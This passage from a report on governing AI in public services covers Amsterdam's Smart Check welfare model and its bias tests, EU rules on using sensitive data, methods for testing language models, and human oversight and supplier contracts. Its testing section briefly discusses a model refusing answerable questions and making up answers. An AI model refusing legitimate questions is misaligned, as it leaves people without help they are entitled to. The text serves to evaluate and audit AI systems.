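The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but precision was lower for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that the two groups had different base rates, about 47% and 60%, so the measures could not all have agreed.

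Amsterdam chose the third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it regarded precision as a matter of efficiency. The choice is defensible, but this measure differs from the false positive rate. If a group had few eligible applicants, the model could wrongly flag most of them and still have wrongly flagged only a small share of the whole group.

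The first serious test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked those the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

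To correct the model, the data team reweighted the training cases. It gave more weight to non-Western applicants whose files had been in order and less to those whose files had merited investigation. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between investigation and features common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

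Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap in precision and put full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, at a greater disadvantage. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

### What the live pilot showed

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model in 2023. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It sent more people to investigation than before, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' flags.

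The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The evidence cannot fully settle the disagreement, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications for comparison. A shadow run would have provided them and spared applicants the investigations.

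Investigations probably rose because a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may account for part of the difference between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the margin of error on the two-point gap would be almost three points. If the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of both groups, the same 22% difference would be harder to attribute to chance. Either way, the pilot was too small to show that the model treated groups equally.

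Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted another 12 months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

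Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks it should never have tried. He argued that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that fixing this could hide unfairness to migrant women in particular postal codes. This narrow objection is sound, because the number of possible subgroups grows much faster than the number of cases available to test them. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and argues that risk profiling itself harms rights including privacy, social security and the presumption of innocence. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

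Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it was also a choice. The city went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than officials do.

Berkers and Chen are right about the comparison, which is the weakest part of the city's decision. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the project because it could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty, a condition that no system or caseworker could meet. Stopping was still reasonable, because the model had shown no clear benefit and the city had no good explanation for the reversal. If the pilot had clearly reduced needless investigations, a similar amount of bias in both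 processes would have been a reason to continue.

Public information about Smart Check has not kept up with the evidence. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still includes claims, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

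Amsterdam could check for bias by nationality only because it knew applicants' nationalities. An agency that deletes such data to avoid discrimination also loses the means of detecting it. The problem is greatest for ethnicity, religion, health and the other "special categories" that EU data protection law protects most strictly. An agency can usually test for bias by nationality, sex or age under the ordinary rules, because these are not special categories.

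Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and to take steps to correct it. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 added Article 4a, which sets out when they may use special categories of data for this purpose. The use must be strictly necessary, and Osborne Clarke's consolidated text lists six further conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
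- technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with records of who used the data
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it
- the supplier deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- the supplier records why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough

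Article 4a extends the same permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to suppliers and deployers of other AI. It explicitly creates no duty for them to look for bias. A ministry may therefore test a purchased fraud model by ethnicity, but the article does not require it to. A ministry that wants the test done has to require it in its own rules.

Bans on sharing personal records make outside review harder, but reviewers can send their tests to the agency that holds the data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists did this in Amsterdam, where European privacy law prevented the city from giving them its applicants' records. The city ran the tests on the real data and returned only totals. This method requires trust, because the city could have altered the results, though the journalists saw no sign that it had. The process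 also exposed a weakness in the city's record-keeping, because officials could not fully reproduce some of their earlier results.

In a conflict, an aid agency's list of households by ethnicity could get people killed. It may be safer to ask a small sample of volunteers for their ethnicity, store their answers apart from the main register, and destroy them after the test, although the result will be less certain.

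### Testing a language model

A language model that recommends outcomes needs the same counts by group. It also needs additional tests, because irrelevant details can change its output. The simplest is to give it the same case twice with one thing altered. A tester might rephrase a letter, translate the file, or change the applicant's name from Peter to Ibrahim. The recommendation should not change if the facts relevant to eligibility are the same.

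Suppose an office takes 200 closed disability claims and has them translated from English into Somali. The model gives these recommendations:

| | Approve the Somali version | Refuse the Somali version |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the English version | 120 | 30 |
| Refuse the English version | 6 | 44 |

The approval rate falls from 75% to 63% when the files are in Somali. The individual changes are more informative than the rates, because they show that 30 claimants lose an approval and only six gain one. The office should also run the same English files twice. If eight recommendations differ between those runs, four in each direction, then chance cannot explain 30 changes one way and six the other. A bilingual reader also has to check the translations, since translation errors may have caused the changes.

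To test how the model handles missing documents, the office removes a decisive paper, such as the consultant's letter, and checks whether the model points out the gap or makes the same recommendation anyway. To look for invented facts, a person checks every statement in a summary against the file and counts those with no support. The same person should list important facts that the summary leaves out.

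The office also needs to know whether the model declines to answer when it should. It could ask the model 100 questions that can be answered from the file and 100 that can't, then count the made-up answers and the needless refusals. It needs both counts because a model that refused every question would make up no answers but would be useless. The test files should resemble real ones, with photographs of creased documents, spelling mistakes and messages that mix two languages.

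The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, has published some results from real services. Its Signpost programme, which gives people in crises local information, tested language models that drafted replies to their questions. In early pilots, the drafts met its quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, but they were not safe to send without staff review. The organisation then built a platform for assistants with narrower purposes, with checks on their output and limits on what they may answer, and has piloted these assistants in eight countries.

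At 75%, the drafts may save an experienced worker a lot of time, but they would be dangerous if sent straight to a family asking where it is safe to cross a border. The figure is also an average across the pilots. The same programme could score 90% in a widely used language and 40% in one with few speakers, and the people who received the worst answers would be those with the fewest other sources of information. An agency planning a similar service should therefore publish its results for each language.

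One of the International Rescue Committee's tests of responsible AI use is whether a system works safely and fairly in dozens of languages. Its teaching assistant for north-east Nigeria, aprendIA, works in local languages and over poor connections, and has grown from about 400 teachers to 4,700. This growth shows that teachers find it usable, but it is much weaker evidence that the advice is equally good in every language.

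Failures in the field suggest further tests. Mahanta and Johnson, in *Beyond the algorithm*, describe GANNET SituationHub, a tool that retrieves documents about a crisis and uses a language model to summarize them. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, it took in government propaganda that looked like ordinary crisis reporting. Reviewers at the Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed, and staff removed it. In another case, the tool cited a UNICEF document but drew its information from a similar report about Cameroon. It also repeatedly merged Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were, until the team reconfigured it to report on each governorate separately.

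A team could test for all three faults before launch by planting known propaganda among the sources, adding two nearly identical reports from different countries, and asking for figures on neighbouring areas where conditions differ sharply. But to choose the propaganda, the team needs someone who can recognise it. Mahanta and Johnson, whose organisation runs the tool, credit people with local knowledge for recognising loaded wording and unreliable sources that the software could not identify.

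### Testing with affected people

People who live with a service know things about it that an analyst would not find in its data. In a camp, several families may share one phone, so a rule that treats a shared number as a sign of fraud would flag all of them. A woman may be registered under a brother-in-law who keeps the money. A translated message may use a word for "suspended" that local people understand as "arrested".

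SAFE AI treats affected communities as experts on their own situation. McElhinney and colleagues scale their involvement to the risk:

| Tier | Typical use | Community involvement | Typical time for the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice that staff can easily reverse, mainly internal | Little or none | 1 to 2 days |
| 2 | Influences targeting or priorities, with human oversight | Targeted co-design | 1 to 2 weeks |
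| 3 | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Full co-design, mandatory | Varies |

An organisation that is unsure of the tier should use the higher one. The cash-aid system could be in Tier 2, because a caseworker reviews each flag, or in Tier 3, because a flag can end a family's income. Under that rule it belongs in Tier 3.

The organisation involves community members while it is still defining the problem and continues to involve them through design. During testing, they help validate the system where applicable, and the organisation then decides whether to proceed, redesign or halt. The cash-aid agency would want to include people it had wrongly suspended, speakers of the smaller languages, and people who have no phone or cannot read. It could give them invented cases and ask them to predict which families the system would flag, and why those flags might be wrong.

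McElhinney and colleagues also refer to communities' rights to consultation and veto. A veto would let a community block a launch over a finding, even when the average results are good. But SAFE AI is voluntary, so a veto works only if the organisation is willing to honour it.

The common objection that consultation takes too long is partly true for new emergencies, and McElhinney and colleagues consider their framework best suited to operations already running. But an agency can consult in advance about tools it expects to need, as it would stockpile tents. The Tier 2 estimate of one to two weeks for the entire process is short compared with most software projects, though it may be optimistic for an organisation doing this for the first time.

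Amsterdam is better evidence for the other objection, that consultation is a token gesture. The city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that the system affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables at the council's urging, then continued the project for another 20 months. The consultation lasted about six months, a small part of a project that began in 2019.

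The council's advice improved the model, but its members had asked whether the city should do this at all, and they had no power to decide that. De Koning doubts that they would ever have approved, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. That may be so, but they had predicted that discrimination was possible. Discrimination later ended the project, after the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte had all approved it.

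An unlimited veto has its own problems, because fifteen people may not represent 35,000 welfare recipients, and the most confident speakers in a camp may belong to the group that already gets the most help. A narrower power is easier to defend. Before testing begins, the agency and the community can agree on which results will stop a launch, such as one language group having a false positive rate twice the average, or most readers misunderstanding a suspension message. They would also agree on who outside the project team decides whether a test has produced one of these results.

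## Human oversight: what is required and what it achieves

Even a well-tested system will produce some wrong output, and most agencies rely on a person to catch the mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, having a caseworker sign every suspension is useful only if it prevents some wrongful suspensions or reduces the harm they cause.

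### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, reject or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A ministry would breach Article 26 if it assigned temporary staff to review flagged cases but gave them no power to keep a payment going.

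Neither article specifies how many errors the overseers must catch. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match from such a system until two people have separately confirmed it. For benefits decisions, a single reviewer is enough.

The 2023 text of Canada's directive guarantees a human final decision only at the two higher impact levels, so a system that drops from Level III to Level II because of its mitigation points loses that guarantee. The directive also doesn't specify how the person should decide, so an official who approves every recommendation after a glance has still formally made the final decision.

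M-25-21, the American memorandum, focuses more on the operator. Federal agencies must ensure that people who use high-impact AI have enough training to interpret and act on its output. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that limits the damage if something goes wrong. In the cash-aid example, a fail-safe could hold back all suspensions if the number of flags suddenly doubled.

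These duties cover a minority of the government's AI systems. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo also points out that the government is cutting its expert workforce while it adopts AI. That may make the memorandum harder to comply with, because agencies would have fewer staff to train as reviewers.

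### Systems that act by themselves

Most oversight rules assume that software produces an output and a person then decides what to do with it. An agentic system takes a series of actions without a person reviewing each one. In the cash-aid programme, such a system might find a household that has not collected its money, send it a message, wait ten days for a reply and then suspend the payments.

SAFE AI has four extra checks for these systems. Before launch, McElhinney and colleagues want the organisation to confirm that:

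- it has defined which actions the system may take alone and which need a person's authorisation
- the system keeps a full log of its actions that people can review afterwards
- there is a reliable way to interrupt the system, and someone has tested it
- a person or function is accountable for each automated step

They also want people to review the output and the action log every month, whatever the risk tier, because numerical measures can miss changes in how such a system behaves.

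Limiting what the system can do on its own probably matters most for cash aid. If it can suspend payments, a family may miss an instalment before a monthly review finds the mistake. The same mistake would only result in a confusing text if the system could do no more than send messages and draft a recommendation. To test the stop mechanism, the agency could start sending a batch of 500 messages to its own staff, interrupt it halfway and count how many still go out.

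Gaube and colleagues doubt that people can oversee several interacting AI systems in real time. Such systems may need limits built in before deployment, which is another reason to decide what the software is allowed to do before choosing who will oversee it.

### What review does to 6,500 flags

At the medium threshold, the cash-aid system flags 6,500 households. If caseworkers spend 15 minutes on each flag, the review takes 1,625 hours, or about a month's work for ten people. Suppose they correct 60% of the wrong flags and mistakenly clear 10% of the right ones.

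| | Eligible households | Ineligible households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 4,900 | 1,600 | 6,500 |
| Cleared by caseworkers | 2,940 | 160 | 3,100 |
| Suspended | 1,960 | 1,440 | 3,400 |

The review spares 2,940 families, which is a large benefit. But it raises the share of correct suspensions only from 25% to 42%, so most of the households the agency suspends are still eligible. If a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, that share needs to be 91%, and these caseworkers would have to correct 97% of the wrong flags to reach it.

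More time might help. If half an hour per flag raised the share of corrected flags from 60% to 80%, wrongful suspensions would fall by 980. The extra 1,625 hours would be about 1.7 hours for each family spared a suspension, which seems worthwhile to protect a month's food money.

The agency could also give its caseworkers fewer flags to review. The next table uses the three thresholds from the earlier error calculations. It keeps the total at 1,625 hours and assumes that caseworkers perform equally well at each threshold.

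| Threshold | Flags | Minutes per flag | Eligible households suspended | Ineligible households found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,980 | 49 | 392 | 900 |
| Medium | 6,500 | 15 | 1,960 | 1,440 |
| Low | 21,500 | 4.5 | 7,840 | 1,710 |

Raising the threshold from medium to high prevents 1,568 wrongful suspensions but misses 540 more ineligible households. Caseworkers would have to correct 92% of the wrong flags at the medium threshold to achieve the same reduction. The assumption of equal skill also makes the low threshold look better than it would be in practice, since few people could check a family's circumstances in four and a half minutes.

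### When the software broke in Allegheny County

All of this depends on the 60% figure, which is invented. It is hard to study whether staff in a live service notice when software is wrong, because researchers cannot ethically give them false scores about real families. However, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did give staff false scores.

Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the people involved. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the software labelled the call a mandatory screen-in. Despite this label, staff could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

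The fault made the software read some records as zero, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to calculate the correct scores and compare them with what staff did. Staff who simply followed the displayed scores would have treated calls with the same score alike, whether or not the score was right.

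Staff responded differently when the displayed label or score was wrong. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.

Social workers' later decisions suggest that they were recognising real risk. A social worker visits each family under investigation and decides whether to open a case. Within the same band of scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the rest.

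The result offers limited reassurance to a benefits agency, because a wrong flag in the cash-aid system is a score that is too high. Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low, but they showed no such clear pattern with scores that were too high, except in the top band. Even in that band, they investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled calls, compared with about 45% of all calls. Many of the wrongly labelled calls may have had a true score just below 18 and deserved a visit anyway, so it is hard to say how many families were investigated only because of the label.

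De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff could resist the errors. Staff heard the call and could open the original records, which were often right when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The software gave no reasons for its scores, which may have encouraged staff to look for themselves. The county did not vary these conditions separately, so the study cannot show which mattered.

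The second reason should worry any agency that plans to use a system for years, because eventually most of its caseworkers will have joined after the launch and will never have judged a file without a flag on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise that people need to oversee it. To guard against this, an agency could have new staff work without the system for some months, or have everyone judge some files unaided.

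### Which errors people follow

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is a tendency to disregard software after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is usually right.

In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed, automation bias appeared mostly in tasks with a checkable answer, such as monitoring a cockpit or making a diagnosis, while algorithm aversion appeared mostly in predictions of how people would behave. A caseworker can check whether a family has moved away, so automation bias is probably the greater danger in the cash-aid example. Time pressure and complicated tasks can make automation bias worse, and being accountable to others for a decision can reduce it.

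People also follow advice selectively. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. So officers can correct a bad recommendation that strikes them as wrong, but a good one may do little to correct their own prejudice.

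This casts doubt on the common hope that software and staff will cancel out each other's mistakes. Suppose the cash-aid system wrongly flags displaced families more often than others, and some caseworkers already suspect those families of registering twice. These caseworkers will then be most inclined to believe the flags that most need correcting. Other experiments have similarly found that people were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from software or a human expert.

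Overrides can add bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on American courts, where judges see a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff did not seem to follow the score more readily for one race than for another.

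Training may help people oversee AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with a similar sample of the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and had a more accurate sense of when to rely on AI. The paper attributes this to their training in decision-making and in AI, which is plausible, but West Point selects its cadets, and they may have differed from the public before the training. A benefits agency would learn more about the effect of training by training a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers first and comparing how many wrong flags each half caught.

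Reviewers' workload may matter as much as their training. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check how a language model had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on kinds of answers the model graded badly. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which would be a poor way to find serious errors.

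These were design workshops with a handful of people, so they cannot be used to estimate how many mistakes a benefits office would miss. But they show that sensible people with more work than they can do will choose what to prioritise. An agency should set those priorities itself, for example by telling caseworkers to spend longest on households with young children or on the types of flag that testing found least reliable.

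### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". He says the rules assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that no empirical evidence shows the rules improve matters. Yet, he argues, the promise of oversight reassures the public and the courts, so agencies can then adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes up his argument.

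Some protections in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues point out that this gives an organisation a reason to put a person somewhere in the process and say little about what the person does. They call this practice "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can also become scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused. If the cash-aid agency suspends a family's aid by mistake, its records will show that a caseworker approved the decision, but may not show that she had 15 minutes for the case, no working phone number for the family and a target of 32 files a day.

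Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding people made the results worse when the AI was better than they were, but adding AI helped when people were better.

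That is a demanding comparison, because a combination can fall short of the better partner and still improve on what the agency does now. The finding is also an average over many tasks, most of them unlike a benefits review. Even so, it means that an agency should not assume a reviewer improves the result. A caseworker who can telephone the family may well add something, because she has information that the software lacks, but she has much less to contribute if she sees only the data the software has already used.

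Human review also cannot make a system reliable when most of its findings are wrong. In Michigan's MiDAS system, only 7% of the fraud findings that the state later reviewed were right. If caseworkers as good as those in the cash-aid example had checked 100 such findings before anyone was accused, they would have corrected 56 of the 93 wrong ones and kept six of the seven right ones. Of the 43 people still accused, 37 would have been innocent, even though the state could truthfully have said that a person had reviewed every accusation.

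Green's claim about the evidence is too strong if he means that people never catch errors, since staff in Allegheny County caught many. His argument is much stronger as a point about the burden of proof. An agency that relies on reviewers to make a system safe should have to show that they do, just as it has to show how accurate the software is. None of the rules in the EU, Canada or the United States clearly requires this.

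### Conditions for effective oversight

The main reply to Green is that oversight can work under certain conditions. Faas and colleagues use a list by Sterz and others, who argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a risk, are in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for instance), and want to do the job properly.

A caseworker can easily meet three of these conditions and fail the fourth. More training would not help a skilled, rested and conscientious caseworker if the software sends the suspension notice at midnight whether or not she has opened the file, because she has no power over the outcome. Nor would it help if she has full authority but sees only a score of 0.83, with no field notes and no way to reach the family.

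Gaube and colleagues break the knowledge condition into three steps. The overseer must have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. For example, a note that a bridge has collapsed may be in another department's files, the caseworker may overlook it on page nine of the case file, or the caseworker may read it without realising that it explains why the family did not collect its money. The first problem calls for shared records, the second for a better screen layout, and the third for local knowledge.

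They also distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Caseworkers review single outputs, so they are badly placed to spot patterns. Each of ten caseworkers might clear a few flags from the district with the broken bridge without seeing anything unusual. An analyst who looks at all 3,100 cleared flags together could see that a fifth of them came from one road, and have the rule changed before the next round.

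This is a good answer to the claim that oversight is bound to fail, but so far it is mostly an argument about design. Gaube and colleagues tried their template for planning oversight on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it usefully revealed that two people shared the oversight duty in a way that risked leaving neither feeling responsible. The exercise tested only whether the template was practical, and showing that it reduces harm would take much stronger evidence.

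Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that regulators will find it hard to test whether oversight meets the legal requirements. An agency can test its own oversight more easily because it controls the files, the staff and the software.

### Measuring what reviewers do

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but even a high rate doesn't show whether people disagree with the software in the right cases. In the cash-aid example, caseworkers reject 3,100 of 6,500 flags, or 48%. If they rejected 48% of flags at random, the override rate would be the same, but they would suspend about 2,560 eligible households instead of 1,960, and find about 840 ineligible ones instead of 1,440.

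The override rate is more useful when the agency breaks it down by caseworker and by group. If the agency assigns files at random, and one caseworker rejects 70% of flags while another rejects 20%, at least one of them is making many mistakes. Rates by nationality or language can reveal the kind of uneven overriding that researchers found in American courts. A difference between groups is not proof of bias, though, because the software may be wrong more often about one of them.

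Time per case can reveal when a proper review was impossible, since nobody can read a forty-page file in 20 seconds. A longer time is not evidence of a good review, because the file may have stayed open while the reviewer was away. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. A mean of 15 minutes could come from four files in five getting three minutes each and the fifth getting 63. The agency should look at the shortest times first, and check whether they become more common late in the day or near a deadline.

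An agency can test its reviewers directly by planting files for which it knows the right answer, such as invented households or closed cases with the details changed, and counting how many wrong flags the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 planted files, the margin is about seven points. Ten files per person would be far too few to rank individual caseworkers, and ranking them this way would probably lead them to look for the planted files.

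Some of the planted flags should be right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The result also depends on how closely the planted files resemble real mistakes. Invented households tend to have tidy records, and the agency can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. It should base the planted files on families it has wrongly suspended, and make sure none of the files can trigger a real payment or suspension.

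Asking caseworkers to judge a file before they see the system's output shows how much the output influences them. They record a first decision, then see the flag, then record a final one. The agency needs to mix in some unflagged files, because otherwise the caseworker knows that every file on her desk has a flag. Suppose the agency does this with 200 files whose correct outcome it has established by thorough investigation:

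| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First decision right | 138 | 12 |
| First decision wrong | 20 | 30 |

Caseworkers were right in 150 cases alone and in 158 with the system, so it helped slightly. With the system, they abandoned a correct judgement in 12 cases, which measures automation bias, and corrected a mistake in 20, which measures what the system adds. An override rate would not measure either effect.

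The method takes longer, because the caseworker has to read the whole file before getting any help. It may also replace one bias with another, because people who have written down an opinion may defend it. The Dutch police officers already preferred advice that agreed with them. An agency could use the method on a sample of files as a measurement, and make it the normal procedure only if the results improve.

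The first judgement also has to be the caseworker's own. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services. Some said that council staff were secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. A reviewer who does this breaches privacy and is also checking one AI system with another, which neither the override rate nor the time per case would reveal. Interviewees also described gaps in human accountability and an unprepared workforce, so banning this use of ChatGPT is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

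Authority is harder to measure, but an agency can at least examine what a caseworker has to do to disagree with the system. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a short guide for aid workers, warns that people will not override a system if doing so feels risky or bureaucratic. It recommends choosing reviewers who have the knowledge and authority to act, and recording every override. In Allegheny County, staff overrode the mandatory label in about a third of cases even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval does not always deter overrides. It might if supervisors refuse most requests, so the agency should count the refusals.

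The cash-aid agency could change the default so that payments continue unless a caseworker confirms the suspension and gives a reason. Clearing a flag would take one click. If caseworkers ran out of time to review a flag, the family would keep receiving payments. The agency would pay some ineligible households for longer, and it can estimate that cost from the number of flags awaiting review.

Protection for staff who disagree with the AI is the hardest to verify. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. An agency can remove such targets and check whether staff who often override the AI get worse appraisals or fewer contract renewals. It can also ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they have approved a suspension they thought was wrong. These checks will miss some caseworkers who have learned not to object, and a survey with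 no complaints could mean either that staff feel safe or that they do not trust the survey.

The agency also needs to know how many families were wrongly suspended. It can investigate a random sample of 300 suspended households and continue paying them in the meantime. If 42% are ineligible, the margin of error is about six points, which is precise enough to show that most suspensions are wrong. A second sample, of households that caseworkers cleared, would show how many ineligible ones they let through. Sampling costs more than counting overrides and does not explain why the reviewers failed. But it measures the harm directly, and the agency can compare the result with the limit on wrongful suspensions it wrote down before launch.

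## What the contract with the supplier must secure

An agency can estimate how many of its suspensions are wrong by investigating a sample of suspended households. To find out why, it has to know which version of the software flagged each household and what data that version used. When an agency buys its software, the supplier usually holds this information, and the contract determines whether the agency can get it.

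### How checks fail without the supplier's help

Suppliers often treat their models as trade secrets. An agency can still test a secret model, but it cannot examine the training data for the test cases.

An unannounced update can invalidate an earlier test. Suppose the supplier of the cash-aid system installs a new version, and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 8%. The system now wrongly flags 7,840 eligible households instead of 4,900. If caseworkers still correct 60% of the wrong flags, they will suspend aid to 1,176 more eligible households. The agency would at least see the number of flags rise. If the number stayed the same but the wrong flags shifted towards one language group, the agency might not notice for months.

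If the case records are stored on the supplier's servers, an agency investigating a fault has to request the evidence from the company responsible. An agency that cannot pay families without the software will probably keep using it after finding a fault, because stopping would hurt everyone on the register.

McElhinney and colleagues point out that a customer has the most leverage before it signs a contract. They advise organisations to treat missing information about a system's behaviour or limits as a risk in itself.

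### The minimum terms in SAFE AI

SAFE AI's minimum list for a humanitarian AI contract has eight items:

- a plain-language statement of what the system does and whom it affects
- clear ownership of the outputs, the training data that comes from using the system, and any improvements to it
- defined liability for AI errors that harm affected people
- a way for affected people to opt out, where technically feasible
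- notice of material changes to the model, its training data or the system, with updated documentation
- a right to audit the system during the contract and after it ends
- exit rights, including data in usable formats and a handover of documentation
- penalties for serious breaches of these commitments

**Audit rights** entitle the agency, or a qualified outsider acting for it, to inspect the model's documentation, the origin of its training data, its logs and its performance records. For low-risk systems, McElhinney and colleagues accept a short clause that establishes the principle. For Tiers 2 and 3, the contract should also specify how often audits happen, who else may carry them out, and whether the agency may share the findings with bodies that serve the whole sector. These rights must continue after the contract ends because families may discover a wrongful suspension, or bring a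 claim about it, after the supplier has left.

**Notice of changes** gives the agency time to repeat its tests before a new version affects anyone. For high-risk or community-facing systems, SAFE AI adds a right to pause or defer an update until the agency has assessed it. With notice alone, the agency could not block a worse version. Some updates repair security holes, so the contract could allow urgent repairs immediately and require the supplier to explain them within a few days.

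**Logs** should record, for each case, the system's version, the data it used, the score and threshold, and what the caseworker then did. Suppose a faulty version ran for nine days and produced 700 of the 6,500 flags. With good logs, the agency can reopen those 700 files instead of having to reopen all 6,500 or leave the affected families to come forward by themselves.

**Test access before signing** lets the agency try the software on its own cases instead of relying on a demonstration that uses the supplier's. An agency that tests only after signing may already have paid for a system it cannot use. The contract should identify the tested version and require the supplier to deliver it. It should also allow the agency to publish the test results, because some software licences forbid this.

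**Data ownership** matters most for caseworkers' corrections. When a caseworker clears a wrong flag, she creates an example that could improve the model. If the supplier owns those examples, the agency has paid its staff to improve someone else's product, and any replacement system has to start without the examples. McElhinney and colleagues also advise sharing only the data a project needs and making the supplier's access expire by default.

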